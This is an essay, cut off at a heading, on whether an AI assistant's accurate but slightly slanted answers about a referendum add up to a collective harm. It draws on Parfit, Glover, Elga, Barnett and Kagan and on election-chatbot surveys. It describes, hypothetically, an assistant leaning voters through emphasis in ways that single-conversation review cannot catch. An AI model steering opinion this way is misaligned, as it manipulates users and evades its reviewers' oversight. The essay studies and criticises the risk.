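# Acceptable AI answers that together shift public opinion, and the ethics of imperceptible contributions to a collective harm

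## How acceptable answers could add up to a harm

A collective harm is a harm that many acts produce together, although no single act seems to make a difference to it. Moral philosophers have argued about such harms since the 1970s, mostly using invented cases. AI assistants provide a new and more realistic one. A single system now answers the same political question for many people, and its answers could together shift public opinion even if each is accurate and fair enough to defend.

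Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum on whether to raise a property tax to pay for new rail lines, and two million of them first ask the same AI assistant about the measure. Each gets an accurate answer whose emphasis leans slightly towards Yes, which raises their chance of voting Yes by half a percentage point, for example from 50% to 50.5%. The expected effect is 10,000 extra Yes votes, which is 0.5% of two million. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

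If the 10,000 would otherwise have voted No, the margin shifts by 20,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. This would reverse the result only if No would otherwise have won by fewer than 20,000 votes. In most referendums, the slant would change the vote count but not the outcome.

### What a reviewer of one conversation can see

In one of the two million answers, the assistant explains what the measure would do, gives three true arguments for it and three true arguments against, and links to the full text. The arguments for Yes happen to come first. The answer gives the benefit to commuters as minutes saved per trip, which is easy to picture, and the cost as a percentage of assessed property value, which isn't. A reviewer who checks the answer for accuracy, relevance and manipulation has no good reason to fail it, because every answer has to put something first and a percentage is an honest way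 to state a tax. This report calls an answer individually acceptable if a fair reviewer who saw only that conversation would pass it.

The reviewer misses the slant, a consistent lean in emphasis or framing towards one side that is hard to see in any single answer. The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose the assistant puts the case for Yes first in 55% of its answers. A reviewer can't detect this from one answer. Even 55 out of 100 would be weak evidence, because an assistant with no lean would put Yes first at least that often in about 18% of samples of that size. Finding 550 out of 1,000 would be much stronger evidence, because an assistant with no lean would reach that number in less than one in a thousand such samples. The reviewer would therefore need to look at more conversations, since checking each one more carefully wouldn't help much.

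The Algorithms+Elections Project's audit *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) illustrates how faint a real lean can be. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races. Each participant asked the same election questions four times through their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had drawn on memory.

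Switching memory on changed the slant by an average of about 0.1 points on that seven-point scale, beyond the ordinary variation between two answers without memory. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Sources and tone hardly differed, and the lean seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Single answers could shift much further than the average. One Michigan Democrat got an answer rated 0 with memory off and another rated −3 with memory on.

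These results are preliminary. The judges were language models, and the researchers measured the slant of the text, not its effect on anyone's vote. Answers leaned towards each user's own party, so the leans might largely cancel out in a count of votes, whereas in the referendum example they all point the same way. The audit is good evidence that a real lean can take hundreds of answers to find, but it provides no evidence that such a lean moves elections.

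*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a citizen who uses AI to generate thousands of passable comments on a proposed regulation, until the agency can no longer read what it receives. The paper places the failure in the aggregate effect, not in any particular comment. A later draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, adds that such harms can come from systems that are helpful, harmless and compliant with policy in every interaction.

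The referendum is closer to what the same researchers call belief homogenization, in which many people rely on a few similarly tuned models and their opinions drift towards the models' defaults, than to the flooded agency. Each comment uses up some of the agency's limited attention, and a referendum has no such limited supply. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that when a newspaper prints something false, its competitors can challenge it in public, while conversations with an assistant are private and leave critics no common place to contest a systematic lean. They also describe the opposite tendency, in which assistants adapt to their users and harden the views those users already hold, and they think it hard to predict which will dominate. The ChatGPT audit fits the hardening better, though it is only one small study.

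### How many people ask

Two million out of ten million is 20%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that American voters were turning to AI tools for nonpartisan research on campaigns and ballot measures, as in the referendum example. It is hard to determine how many voters do this.

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of US adults said they were doing so, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people in mid-October 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 21% from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. The Algorithms+Elections Project gives a range of 8% to 40%, depending on how the question is asked, and takes the upper figure from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

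Much of the spread comes from wording. Pew's 8% are people who said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. AP-NORC counted people who had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, so its figure includes people who had not yet done so. The purpose also matters. In the same AP-NORC poll, only 10% had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. A question about politics in general also includes far more people than a question about one election. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, roughly 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so about 44% did at least occasionally.

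Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend on how often someone must do so to count. When Pew Research Center asked in 2025 how often people got news this way, 2% answered often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. The total is 25% if "rarely" counts and 9% if it doesn't. In February 2026, Pew asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question about getting news from chatbots, and those who said yes made up 13% of all adults (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026).

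Questions about chatbots may also miss people who get AI answers elsewhere. In that February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% said they used a chatbot at all. Someone who searches for a ballot measure and reads the AI summary may well tell a pollster that they never asked a chatbot anything. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents and synthetic AI surveys among polling's other problems, though nobody has shown how much of the gap between these figures they explain.

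So 20% is within the range for the United States, and towards the high end if it means people who knowingly consult a chatbot about a particular vote. The example would have 800,000 users and 4,000 extra Yes votes with Pew's 8%, and four million users and 20,000 extra votes with 40%. The assumption that everyone asks the same assistant is more realistic than it looks, because 44% of adults told Pew in February that they used ChatGPT. That is about nine in ten chatbot users, though many of them use other chatbots too.

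The effect also depends on who asks. Of the 8% of U.S. adults who Pew found use chatbots for election information, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the survey. But in a poll of registered voters described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, only 9% of those undecided about the congressional vote thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters. If that pattern holds for referendums, the people whom a slight lean in a chatbot's answers could most easily sway are the least likely to encounter it.

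### Four questions

Even if the numbers are right, it is unclear what, if anything, has gone wrong. The open questions are whether any one answer makes things worse, whether the joint shift is a harm, who is responsible for it, and whom, if anyone, it wrongs. People who argue about cases like this often confuse these questions, but answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, someone can consistently think that no single answer hurt anybody and that the company should still have removed the slant.

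In the plainest sense, to harm someone is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. An act is wrong when the person who does it ought not to do it. An act can be harmful or wrong without being both. A baker who opens a better shop across the street harms the old baker but does nothing wrong. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has acted wrongly, even though nobody was harmed. Wronging someone is narrower than acting wrongly. It means violating a claim that a particular person or group holds. If Ana breaks a promise to Ben, she wrongs him, and he can complain about it in a way that a stranger can't. Philosophers disagree about whether every wrong act must wrong somebody.

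Whether the shift of 10,000 votes is a harm may depend on how the rail lines turn out. If Yes wins because of the shift and the lines are a waste of money, taxpayers are worse off. If the lines are a success, most people may be better off, and a critic of the assistant has to find the harm elsewhere, perhaps in a lean that voters didn't know about helping to decide a public question. It is also unclear what to compare the shift with, because a voter who hadn't asked the assistant might have read a campaign leaflet instead, and no answer gives everything equal weight.

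Responsibility is also hard to assign. Perhaps nobody at the company wanted Yes to win. Engineers selected training data, raters preferred some draft answers to others, the model produced the text, and users decided to ask and then decided how to vote. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. But unlike the acts of two million strangers, the two million answers all come from one model with one answering policy, a general way of responding to everyone who sends a given kind of question. The company can examine and change that policy.

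A user who voted No anyway can't point to anything she lost from her own conversation. The users whose votes did change can't know it, because nothing distinguishes them from people who would have voted Yes regardless. People who voted No without ever using the assistant may have the strongest complaint if their side loses, but only if somebody owed them an assistant without a lean.

### Two ways to be half a point likelier

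Whether a single answer makes anything worse depends on what the half point consists of. It could mean that every user is certain to become slightly more favourable to the rail lines. Each answer is then an imperceptible contribution, an act whose effect is too small for the person affected to notice. Or it could mean that the answer changes the vote of one user in 200 and has no effect on the others. Such a change is unlikely for any given user, but it is the largest effect an answer can have on a vote.

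The total is the same either way. If users change their votes independently of one another, the number who switch will nearly always fall between 9,700 and 10,300, and nobody could tell from the count how the half-point shift came about. Both descriptions may be true, since a slight shift in everyone's leaning could change the votes of the few who were already on the verge of switching.

For the ethics of a single answer, though, it matters whether the effect is an imperceptible nudge or a possible changed vote. The usual defence is the no-difference argument, which holds that an act is permissible if it is certain to leave nobody worse off. This argument has some force when nobody can feel the nudge. The philosopher Derek Parfit challenged it by imagining harmless torturers, each of whom adds an amount of pain too small for the victim to notice. The argument fails for a changed vote because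 the answer is not certain to be harmless. One answer in 200 changes a vote, and one vote has a very small chance of deciding the referendum. That makes the example a triggering case, in which most acts change nothing but a few cross a threshold and bring about a large effect. Someone who defends the single answer in this case has to show that the chance is too small to count, rather than claim that the answer did nothing.

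## Parfit's harmless torturers and the argument that one more makes no difference

Philosophers have mostly tested the no-difference argument on cases in which each act has an effect too small for anyone to notice. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover published an early example in 1975. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. The bandits return the next week with some moral qualms, which fade when they notice that each lunch consists of 100 baked beans. Nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes the passage, in which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", although the plates are as empty as after the first raid.

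Glover thought the second raid was no better than the first. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on his paper, explains his principle that when an act adds too little to a harm for anyone to notice, we should count it as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. Each bandit takes a hundred beans, and each bean is a hundredth of a lunch, so each bandit has taken the equivalent of one lunch. Glover distinguished such cases from elections, where a sharp threshold separates the outcomes and a single vote either takes the count across it or changes nothing.

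In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit adapted Jonathan Glover's example of stolen beans into one about pain. In what he called the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. Every victim starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any one turn, but is in severe pain by the end.

The torturers then reorganise so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every switch still turns a thousand times a day and every victim ends up in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers. Hardly anyone thinks the new arrangement makes them innocent, but it is hard to explain why it doesn't.

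### The argument in steps

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, reduces the case to one victim and a thousand people, each of whom decides independently whether to raise a hand. The number of raised hands sets the level of a "discomfort machine". Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 1,000 is horrible, but the victim can't tell any level from the next. The no-difference argument then goes as follows:

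1. Whatever the others do, raising your hand moves the machine up by exactly one level.
2. The victim can't tell any level from the one above it.
3. One level is worse for the victim than another only if the victim can tell them apart.
4. So, whatever the others do, raising your hand leaves the victim no worse off.
5. If only one person's well-being is at stake, an act that is certain to leave that person no worse off is permissible.
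6. So you may raise your hand.

All thousand people can reason this way, and if they all act on it, the victim suffers horribly. Steps 1 and 2 are stipulated in the case, so a critic has to find the fault in step 3 or step 5, and Parfit had a reply to each.

### Can pain get worse unnoticed?

Against step 3, Parfit held that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If it couldn't, level 1 would be no worse than level 0, level 2 would be no worse than level 1, and so on. If "no worse than" also carries over from each pair to the next, level 1,000 is no worse than level 0, which is absurd. One of these assumptions must be false, and Parfit rejected the idea that a pain can't be worse unless the sufferer notices. He pointed out that people make small mistakes when they report their own experiences, and saw no reason they couldn't also be slightly wrong about how much they want a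 pain to stop.

Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, makes this easier to accept by separating how a pain feels from what the sufferer believes about it. The victim has to compare the pain with an earlier one from memory, which doesn't keep every detail, so the pain can feel slightly worse without the victim realising it. Chappell also calculates that one press adds, on average, a thousandth of the total increase in pain to each of a thousand victims, which is about as much pain as fully torturing one person. On this view, each torturer does just as much harm as in the Bad Old Days, but divides it among a thousand victims.

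### Sets of acts that together harm

Parfit's reply to step 5 works even if unnoticed pain is impossible. He held that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In his simplest example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. If either person had not fired, the man would still have died, so neither would have acted wrongly if only the effects of single acts mattered. Parfit said that they do act wrongly because together they kill him.

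This set-of-acts principle needs some limit on who belongs to the set. The man would have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes Astaire.

Chappell uses another pair of killers to show how the limit works. Sam is about to kill someone and is sure to succeed. Jane kills the same person moments earlier, because it is the only way to save another innocent life. If Jane is willing to do this only because Sam would have killed the victim anyway, the smallest group is Sam alone, and Jane does nothing wrong. If she would have done it regardless, the group is Sam and Jane, and both act wrongly.

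The limit works badly for the torturers. Sparing the victims severe pain doesn't require all thousand torturers to stay at home. Perhaps any 900 would be enough. There is then no single smallest group, and each torturer can name one that leaves him out. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why each couldn't say that his act makes no difference and so isn't part of the set that does. She adds that Parfit admitted in 1986 that his limits excluded the acts he had meant to capture. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects to the smallest-group test even in cases like the two gunmen, because he thinks it compares what happened with the wrong alternative.

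One possible repair is to look at what people intend. Nefsky discusses the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that people act together when each intends to do their part in a common project. The torturers plausibly meet this condition, but drivers whose exhaust fumes add up do not. Two million answers to separate users also serve no obvious common project, at least if nobody at the company wanted Yes to win.

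Nefsky also doubts that taking part is enough to make an act wrong. Suppose two friends have a picnic, and one ruins a gardener's flowers with the blanket while the other is fetching the drinks. The friend who fetched them may owe the gardener an apology, but she did nothing wrong. Someone could say the same of a torturer whose button press makes no difference. A supporter of Kutz can answer that the torturers, unlike the picnickers, knew what their project would do.

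Parfit preferred to explain the wrong by the effects of single acts, because one of his cases involves no group. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button, and the effect is the same as if 500 colleagues had pressed theirs first. Parfit thought this torturer acts wrongly too, since it can hardly matter whether the rest of the pain comes from other people or from nature. A similar question arises for an assistant whose slight lean adds to one that voters have already picked up from newspapers, leaflets and relatives. If the assistant's contribution is objectionable, it seems no less objectionable because the other contributions came from elsewhere.

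### Shrader-Frechette on risk

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed with Parfit that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but thought his explanation was too simple for real cases. Parfit writes about harm in general but discusses only pain. Yet someone can damage a person's interests without their knowledge, or expose them to a dose of a chemical that they never feel. Torturers with identical buttons are also unusual because each knows what all the others are doing.

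In real cases, people often don't know how much others have contributed to a harm, and that ignorance can be convenient. Shrader-Frechette describes how fallout from nuclear weapons tests exposed about 400,000 American servicemen to radiation between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors claimed that the radiation had caused injuries and deaths, but by the time she wrote, courts had awarded benefits to only ten. The claimants had trouble proving that all the other exposures needed to cause the damage had occurred. A company that keeps records of its assistant's conversations would find it harder to claim that nobody knows how many similar answers there were.

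She also saw no easy way to work out each person's share of the responsibility. In a Michigan case about the drug diethylstilbestrol, nobody could establish which manufacturer had supplied which victim, so the court divided liability among the manufacturers by market share. This is a workable way to divide damages, but it doesn't show which act harmed whom.

Her alternative was to treat an increase in the risk of harm as a harm. A press of the button can then harm the victim without causing any pain, because it brings the victim closer to the point at which pain or damage begins. This suits a slanted answer well, since adding half a percentage point to the chance of voting Yes is already a change in probability. It is less effective against step 3, because someone who accepts that step thinks no level is ever worse than the one below it, so there is no dangerous point for a press to bring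 closer. To answer that person, a critic has to show that the steps can't all be harmless.

### Elga's proof

Elga's proof does this in four lines. Suppose a fair lottery with a thousand tickets decides the level of the discomfort machine. In the low lottery, the tickets carry levels 0 to 999. In the high lottery, every ticket's level is one higher, so they run from 1 to 1,000.

| Ticket drawn | Low lottery | High lottery |
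|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 0 | Level 1 |
| 2 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 3 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| … | … | … |
| 1,000 | Level 999 | Level 1,000 |

Now assume, as the no-difference argument does, that no level is worse than the one below it and that step 5 is true.

1. Whichever ticket comes up, the high lottery gives the victim a level just one higher than the low lottery would have done, and so no worse. By step 5, it is permissible to put the victim through the high lottery instead of the low one.
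2. If that is permissible, and nothing but the victim's well-being is at stake, the high lottery can't be worse for the victim than the low one.
3. But it is worse. Each level from 1 to 999 has the same chance in both lotteries. The only difference is that a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort has become a one-in-a-thousand chance of horrible discomfort.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other. So if step 5 is true, some level must be worse than the one below it.

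Line 2 relies on a principle Elga calls Harm: if it is permissible to subject someone to one prospect rather than another, the first is no worse for them than the second. The case excludes promises and other people's interests, which would make the principle doubtful. Line 3 relies on a principle about trading chances. Nobody with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 billion would swap it for the same chance of a year of extreme discomfort, and adding the same other prizes to both tickets wouldn't make the swap any better.

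The lottery can arise from uncertainty about what other people will do. Suppose you have no idea how many of the other 999 people will raise their hands, so you think every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely. The victim then faces the high lottery if you raise your hand and the low lottery if you keep it down.

Elga doesn't show which of the two assumptions is false. Someone can still believe that no level is worse than the one below, but must then give up step 5. The no-difference argument fails either way. The proof also doesn't identify a harmful level. According to some theories of vagueness, it can be true that some level is worse than the one below it without this being true of any particular level.

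A torturer who knows that all 999 others have pressed could claim that his own press, from level 999 to level 1,000, is one of the harmless ones. Elga's proof doesn't rule that out. But the torturer needs a reason that applies to his press in particular. The victim's inability to tell the difference isn't enough, because it applies equally to every press.

### Barnett's staircase

Elga adapted his proof from an argument that uses different people instead of different tickets. Barnett's *No Free Lunch* starts from another of Parfit's cases, in which many donors each pour a pint of water into a cart for an equal number of thirsty people in the desert. With ten thousand donors and ten thousand thirsty people, each pint gives every person one extra drop, which seems too little to relieve anyone's thirst.

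Barnett then imagines the ten thousand travellers on a staircase with ten thousand steps and a canteen on each step. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the one on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller on step 1 suggests that everyone else move down one step while she goes to the top. If one drop never makes a difference, the others lose nothing and she gains a great deal, so total suffering must go down. But there is still one traveller on every step. If the travellers are alike, rearranging them can't have reduced the total, so one drop must sometimes make a difference.

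The staircase is meant to avoid a dispute, chiefly between Shelly Kagan and Nefsky, about whether step-by-step reasoning like Parfit's proves anything. Pulling out one hair never seems to make a man bald, but few people conclude that one particular hair must. Barnett compares two arrangements of the same canteens instead of moving up the scale one drop at a time.

Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, found a way to resist Barnett's argument, which assumes that a group can't suffer more unless some member does. A defender of the view that single drops never matter could say that the 9,999 travellers who move down suffer more as a group, although none of them suffers more individually. That sounds odd for suffering but less so for some other states of mind. If one member of a divided committee becomes even surer of her own view, the committee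 may be more confused although none of its members is.

They then gave an argument that doesn't depend on large groups. Suppose that 100 drops is the smallest amount that ever affects anyone's suffering, and that Dee and Ed have 500 drops each. If Dee gets 100 more and Ed loses 99, Dee suffers less and Ed suffers no more, so there is less suffering in total. Dee now has 600 drops and Ed has 401. Next, Ed gets 100 more and Dee loses 99, which reduces the total suffering again for the same reason. After two improvements they should be better off than when they started, yet each has 501 drops, only one more than before. It is hard to believe that one extra drop each could help the pair if nothing under 100 drops ever helps anyone.

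Carlson and colleagues also corrected Barnett's conclusion that the travellers will suffer more if a donor keeps her pint. His argument proves only that a drop makes a difference at some point between an empty canteen and a full one. A particular donor's pint might not take any traveller past such a point, and she would need to know more about thirst to tell whether it does.

In a 2022 reply to Barnett, Martin Montminy rejects both Barnett's view and the view that tiny contributions never matter. He argues that in a range of cases it is indeterminate whether one drop makes any difference, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. This removes Barnett's simple answer to the donor, but it doesn't save the no-difference argument, which requires certainty that the act leaves nobody worse off. Nobody can be certain of that if there is no fact about whether the act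 makes a difference.

### A thousand users and one more answer each

The staircase also applies to an assistant, with slanted answers in place of drops. Suppose a thousand users have asked the same assistant about the rail lines. The first has had no slanted answers, the second has had one, the third has had two, and so on up to the last, who has had 999. The users are otherwise alike. Each then asks again and gets one more slanted answer, which is acceptable like the others.

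Before this round, the users had received from 0 to 999 slanted answers, with one user at each number, and after it they had received from 1 to 1,000. The only change in the spread is that the group now has a user who has had a thousand slanted answers instead of one who has had none. If a thousand slanted answers seriously distort someone's judgement, the users as a group are worse off. It is hard to see how that could happen unless at least one of the new answers did some damage, contrary to the claim that one more never makes a user's judgement worse.

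The argument assumes that the effects of slanted answers add up, and only evidence about real users can show whether they do. For instance, the answers might stop having any effect after the tenth. A user who had read a thousand would then still be worse off than one who had read none, but the first ten would have done all the damage. If slanted answers never changed anyone's opinion, there would be no joint effect.

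The referendum example is different because each of its two million users gets only one slanted answer. The effects add up in the vote count rather than in any one person's judgement, so Elga's proof fits better. Suppose a taxpayer will lose money if Yes wins, and let the level of the machine be the number of slanted answers, from none to two million. If she would be much worse off with two million than with none, the same four lines apply, using a lottery with two million tickets. The answers therefore can't all be harmless to her, so harmlessness can't be what makes them all permissible.

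A small effect on many people might matter less than a large effect on one. Barnett compares giving one traveller a whole pint with giving ten thousand travellers a drop each. Even if both relieve the same amount of suffering, the whole pint can seem more important. A theory from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve would explain this. Roughly, it holds that a weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if the person with the weaker claim would be permitted to satisfy it rather than satisfy someone else's stronger claim. Nobody may secure a drop for herself if that deprives another person of a pint, so the claims to single drops don't count against the claim to the pint.

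On Voorhoeve's theory, if an assistant nudges a thousand users once each and misleads another user a thousand times, the thousand users' complaints might be too small to compete with the one user's. Barnett leaves the question open because the theory has problems of its own. Even if the theory is correct, it only ranks small effects below larger ones and doesn't make them harmless.

### Why belief is not like pain

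Step 3, that an unnoticed change can't be for the worse, is plausible for pain because pain may be nothing beyond how it feels. If the victim feels no difference, there may be none. But a voter's beliefs can shift enough to raise her chance of voting Yes from 50% to 50.5% without her feeling any change. Researchers could still detect the rise by randomly giving some voters slanted answers and others balanced ones, then comparing how the two groups voted. So a voter's failure to notice a change is much weaker evidence that nothing changed than a torture victim's would be.

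But more pain is bad in itself, whereas a slightly more favourable view of some rail lines isn't. The lines might be a good idea, in which case the user has moved towards the truth. So although it is easier to show that an unnoticed change is real with belief than with pain, it is harder to show that the change is for the worse.

The reply that Carlson and colleagues suggested to Barnett is also more convincing when applied to belief. One of their own examples is about understanding. Alice and Bob understand the same parts of the university system, and then Alice forgets one part and learns about another that Bob doesn't know. Together they now understand more of the system than before, although neither does individually.

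The reverse could happen with an assistant. If Alice has read about the cost of the rail lines and Bob about the benefits, and both then rely on the same short list of arguments, each may know as much as before while together they know less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had a similar worry about belief homogenization. A defender of the single answer could use this point to escape Barnett's conclusion, since the group might lose knowledge even though none of its members does. But this would be an awkward way to defend the assistant, because it means conceding that a series of acceptable answers can leave the electorate knowing less.

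### Are the acceptable answers wrong after all?

Parfit's set-of-acts principle is compatible with the assumption that each answer is acceptable. According to the principle, whether an answer is wrong can depend on what happens in all the other conversations, which the reviewer doesn't see. So an answer can pass review and still belong to a set of answers that together do harm.

It is less clear which answers belong to the set. Suppose that No would have won the referendum by 12,000 votes, but the slant turned 10,000 No votes into Yes votes, so Yes won by 8,000. Undoing about 4,000 of those changes would have been enough to stop Yes from winning. Under Parfit's limit, then, the group that did the harm consists of about 4,000 answers that each changed a vote. A vast number of groups fit that description, and there is no reason to pick one over another. The 1.99 million answers that changed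 no vote, 199 of every 200, belong to none of these groups, so the principle, taken strictly, does not condemn them. It also does not settle whether any particular one of the other 10,000 was wrong.

Without the limit, the principle condemns too much. A torturer always has the better option of leaving the button alone, but an assistant that refused to discuss the referendum would deprive two million people of accurate information. Putting No first would be no better if most other answers did the same. Suppose the company corrected the slant, so that the case for Yes came first in 50% of answers instead of 55%. Most users who would have seen Yes first would still see it first, perhaps in the same words. Nobody could complain about those answers, so it would be strange if the same words had been wrong before the correction.

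Parfit's fuller version of the principle, written for the torturers, applies only to people who know that together they would cause suffering and who believe that enough of the others will act. The torturers meet both conditions. A company that has only checked conversations one at a time may not, but one that has compared a thousand answers and found a slant comes much closer. This makes it easier to object to a company that knowingly leaves the slant in its answering policy than to any one of the answers. It leaves open whether a model that gives two million answers is one agent or many.

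## Chicken purchases, votes and the small chance of a large effect

Applying Parfit's set-of-acts principle requires working out which acts together did the harm. It may be easier to estimate how likely each act was to cause the harm. Kagan (2011) took this approach in *Do I Make a Difference?* to defend consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right or wrong. Consequentialists seem unable to object to an act that makes no difference, even when many such acts together do great harm. Kagan replied that each act might make a difference, and that a small chance of a large harm is enough to count against it.

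His main example is buying a chicken at a supermarket. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the buyer enjoys eating it. The chickens on the counter are already dead, and the butcher doesn't order a replacement each time he sells one. Suppose he keeps up with demand by ordering a crate of 25 after every 25 sales. Then 24 purchases in 25 change nothing, and one leads a farm to raise and slaughter 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken. For a crate of any size T, the expected harm is T chickens times a 1 in T chance, which is always one chicken.

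Kagan then clarifies that a customer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, all of them make a difference, not just the 25th, because the butcher would have ordered nothing had any one of them stayed away. If 67 people buy one, he orders two crates, as he would have done for 66, so nobody makes a difference, not even the 50th customer. A customer who has no information about the total should still put the chance of making a difference at 1 in 25.

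The argument depends on that ignorance. Kagan imagines a call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove that exactly 66 other chickens will sell today. He accepts that a consequentialist would then have no objection to buying one more, leaving aside the purchase's influence on other people. Chappell, in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), takes a similar view of someone who knows that everyone else will cause a harm whatever she does. He thinks it is sensible to excuse her because the others are at fault. This excuse is less convincing for an assistant, since it also gave the other 1,999,999 slanted answers.

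### The chance of changing the result

A referendum has an unusually sharp trigger, because Yes needs more than half of the votes. In the case where the slant turned a 12,000-vote win for No into an 8,000-vote win for Yes, no single answer decided the result, because Yes would still have won by at least 7,998 votes without that answer. The users were in the same position as the 67 chicken customers. If Yes had won by two votes, each of the 10,000 changed votes would have been decisive, because moving any one of them back to No would have produced a tie and defeated the measure.

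Nobody knows the margin when the assistant gives its answers, so what matters at that point is the forecast. Let the margin be Yes votes minus No votes before any effect of the slant. Suppose the polls point to an even race, and the margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 200,000 votes. The margin will then fall within 200,000 votes of a tie about two times in three. The height of the curve at zero is 1/(200,000 × √2π), or about 2 in a million for each vote of margin. The rest is multiplication:

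1. Switching one vote from No to Yes moves the margin by 2, so it changes the result with a probability of about 4 in a million.
2. One slanted answer has a 0.5% chance of switching a vote, so it changes the result with a probability of about 2 in 100 million.
3. All two million answers together switch about 10,000 votes and move the margin by 20,000, so they change the result with a probability of about 4%.

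One answer's chance of deciding the referendum is the chance that all two million answers together change the result, divided by two million, just as the expected harm of buying one chicken is an equal share of the total harm. This refutes the claim that a single answer can't matter, because each one has an expected effect on the result even though nobody will ever be able to identify the one that decided it.

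### Slack in the system

The chance can be much smaller than this if people know roughly where the threshold is. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest. If sales passed 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra T-shirts, an expected effect of one T-shirt per purchase. But anyone who knows the sales figures can be almost certain that Richard won't sell exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of a purchase is close to zero.

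Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack. Unsold meat goes to dog food manufacturers, and ranchers may respond to a bad year by feeding their cattle less instead of raising fewer. He therefore argues that it is a mistake to infer each person's expected harm by dividing the total harm by the number of people who together cause it.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that slack changes where the thresholds are but doesn't remove them. A purchase from Richard is harmless in expectation only because the customer knows so much about his business. Not even industry experts know where the thresholds are in the world chicken market, especially over the long run, when low profits might discourage investment in farms. Hedden also points out that if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, a purchase is wrong even if its expected effect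 is only a hundredth of a chicken.

This is a good reply about chickens, but Hedden accepts that voting is different, because polls show voters roughly how far they are from the threshold. Suppose the polls put one side 800,000 votes ahead, or 54% to 46%, with the same standard deviation. A tie is now four standard deviations from the forecast, where the bell curve is about 3,000 times lower than at its centre. The chance that all two million answers together change the result falls from 4% to about 1 in 75,000. (A more exact calculation gives 1 in 61,000 if No is ahead and 1 in 91,000 if Yes is, because the slant helps Yes.)

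The joint chance depends on how far the forecast can be trusted. A standard deviation of 200,000 votes is two percentage points of the total, and referendum polls can be wrong by much more. With the same lead and a standard deviation of 600,000, the joint chance would be about 1 in 180.

| Forecast lead | Standard deviation | One switched vote | One answer | All two million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
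| None | 200,000 | 4 in a million | 2 in 100 million | 4% |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 1.3 in a billion | 7 in a trillion | 1 in 75,000 |
| 800,000 | 600,000 | 5 in 10 million | 3 in a billion | 1 in 180 |

The lead differs somewhat from Richard's surplus of T-shirts. Budolfson objected that one purchase might have far less than an equal share of the joint effect. In the referendum, if the forecast is reliable, one answer keeps roughly its equal share, because the lead probably protects the result from two million slight nudges as well as from one. To overturn a lead of 800,000, the assistant would have to switch the votes of 400,000 people, one in five of its users. So a company can't excuse each answer by pointing to the lead while admitting that the answers together were dangerous.

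The calculation leaves out other kinds of slack. For instance, a campaign that sees its support slipping may buy more advertising, which could cancel part of a lean before anyone votes.

### Is such a small chance worth counting?

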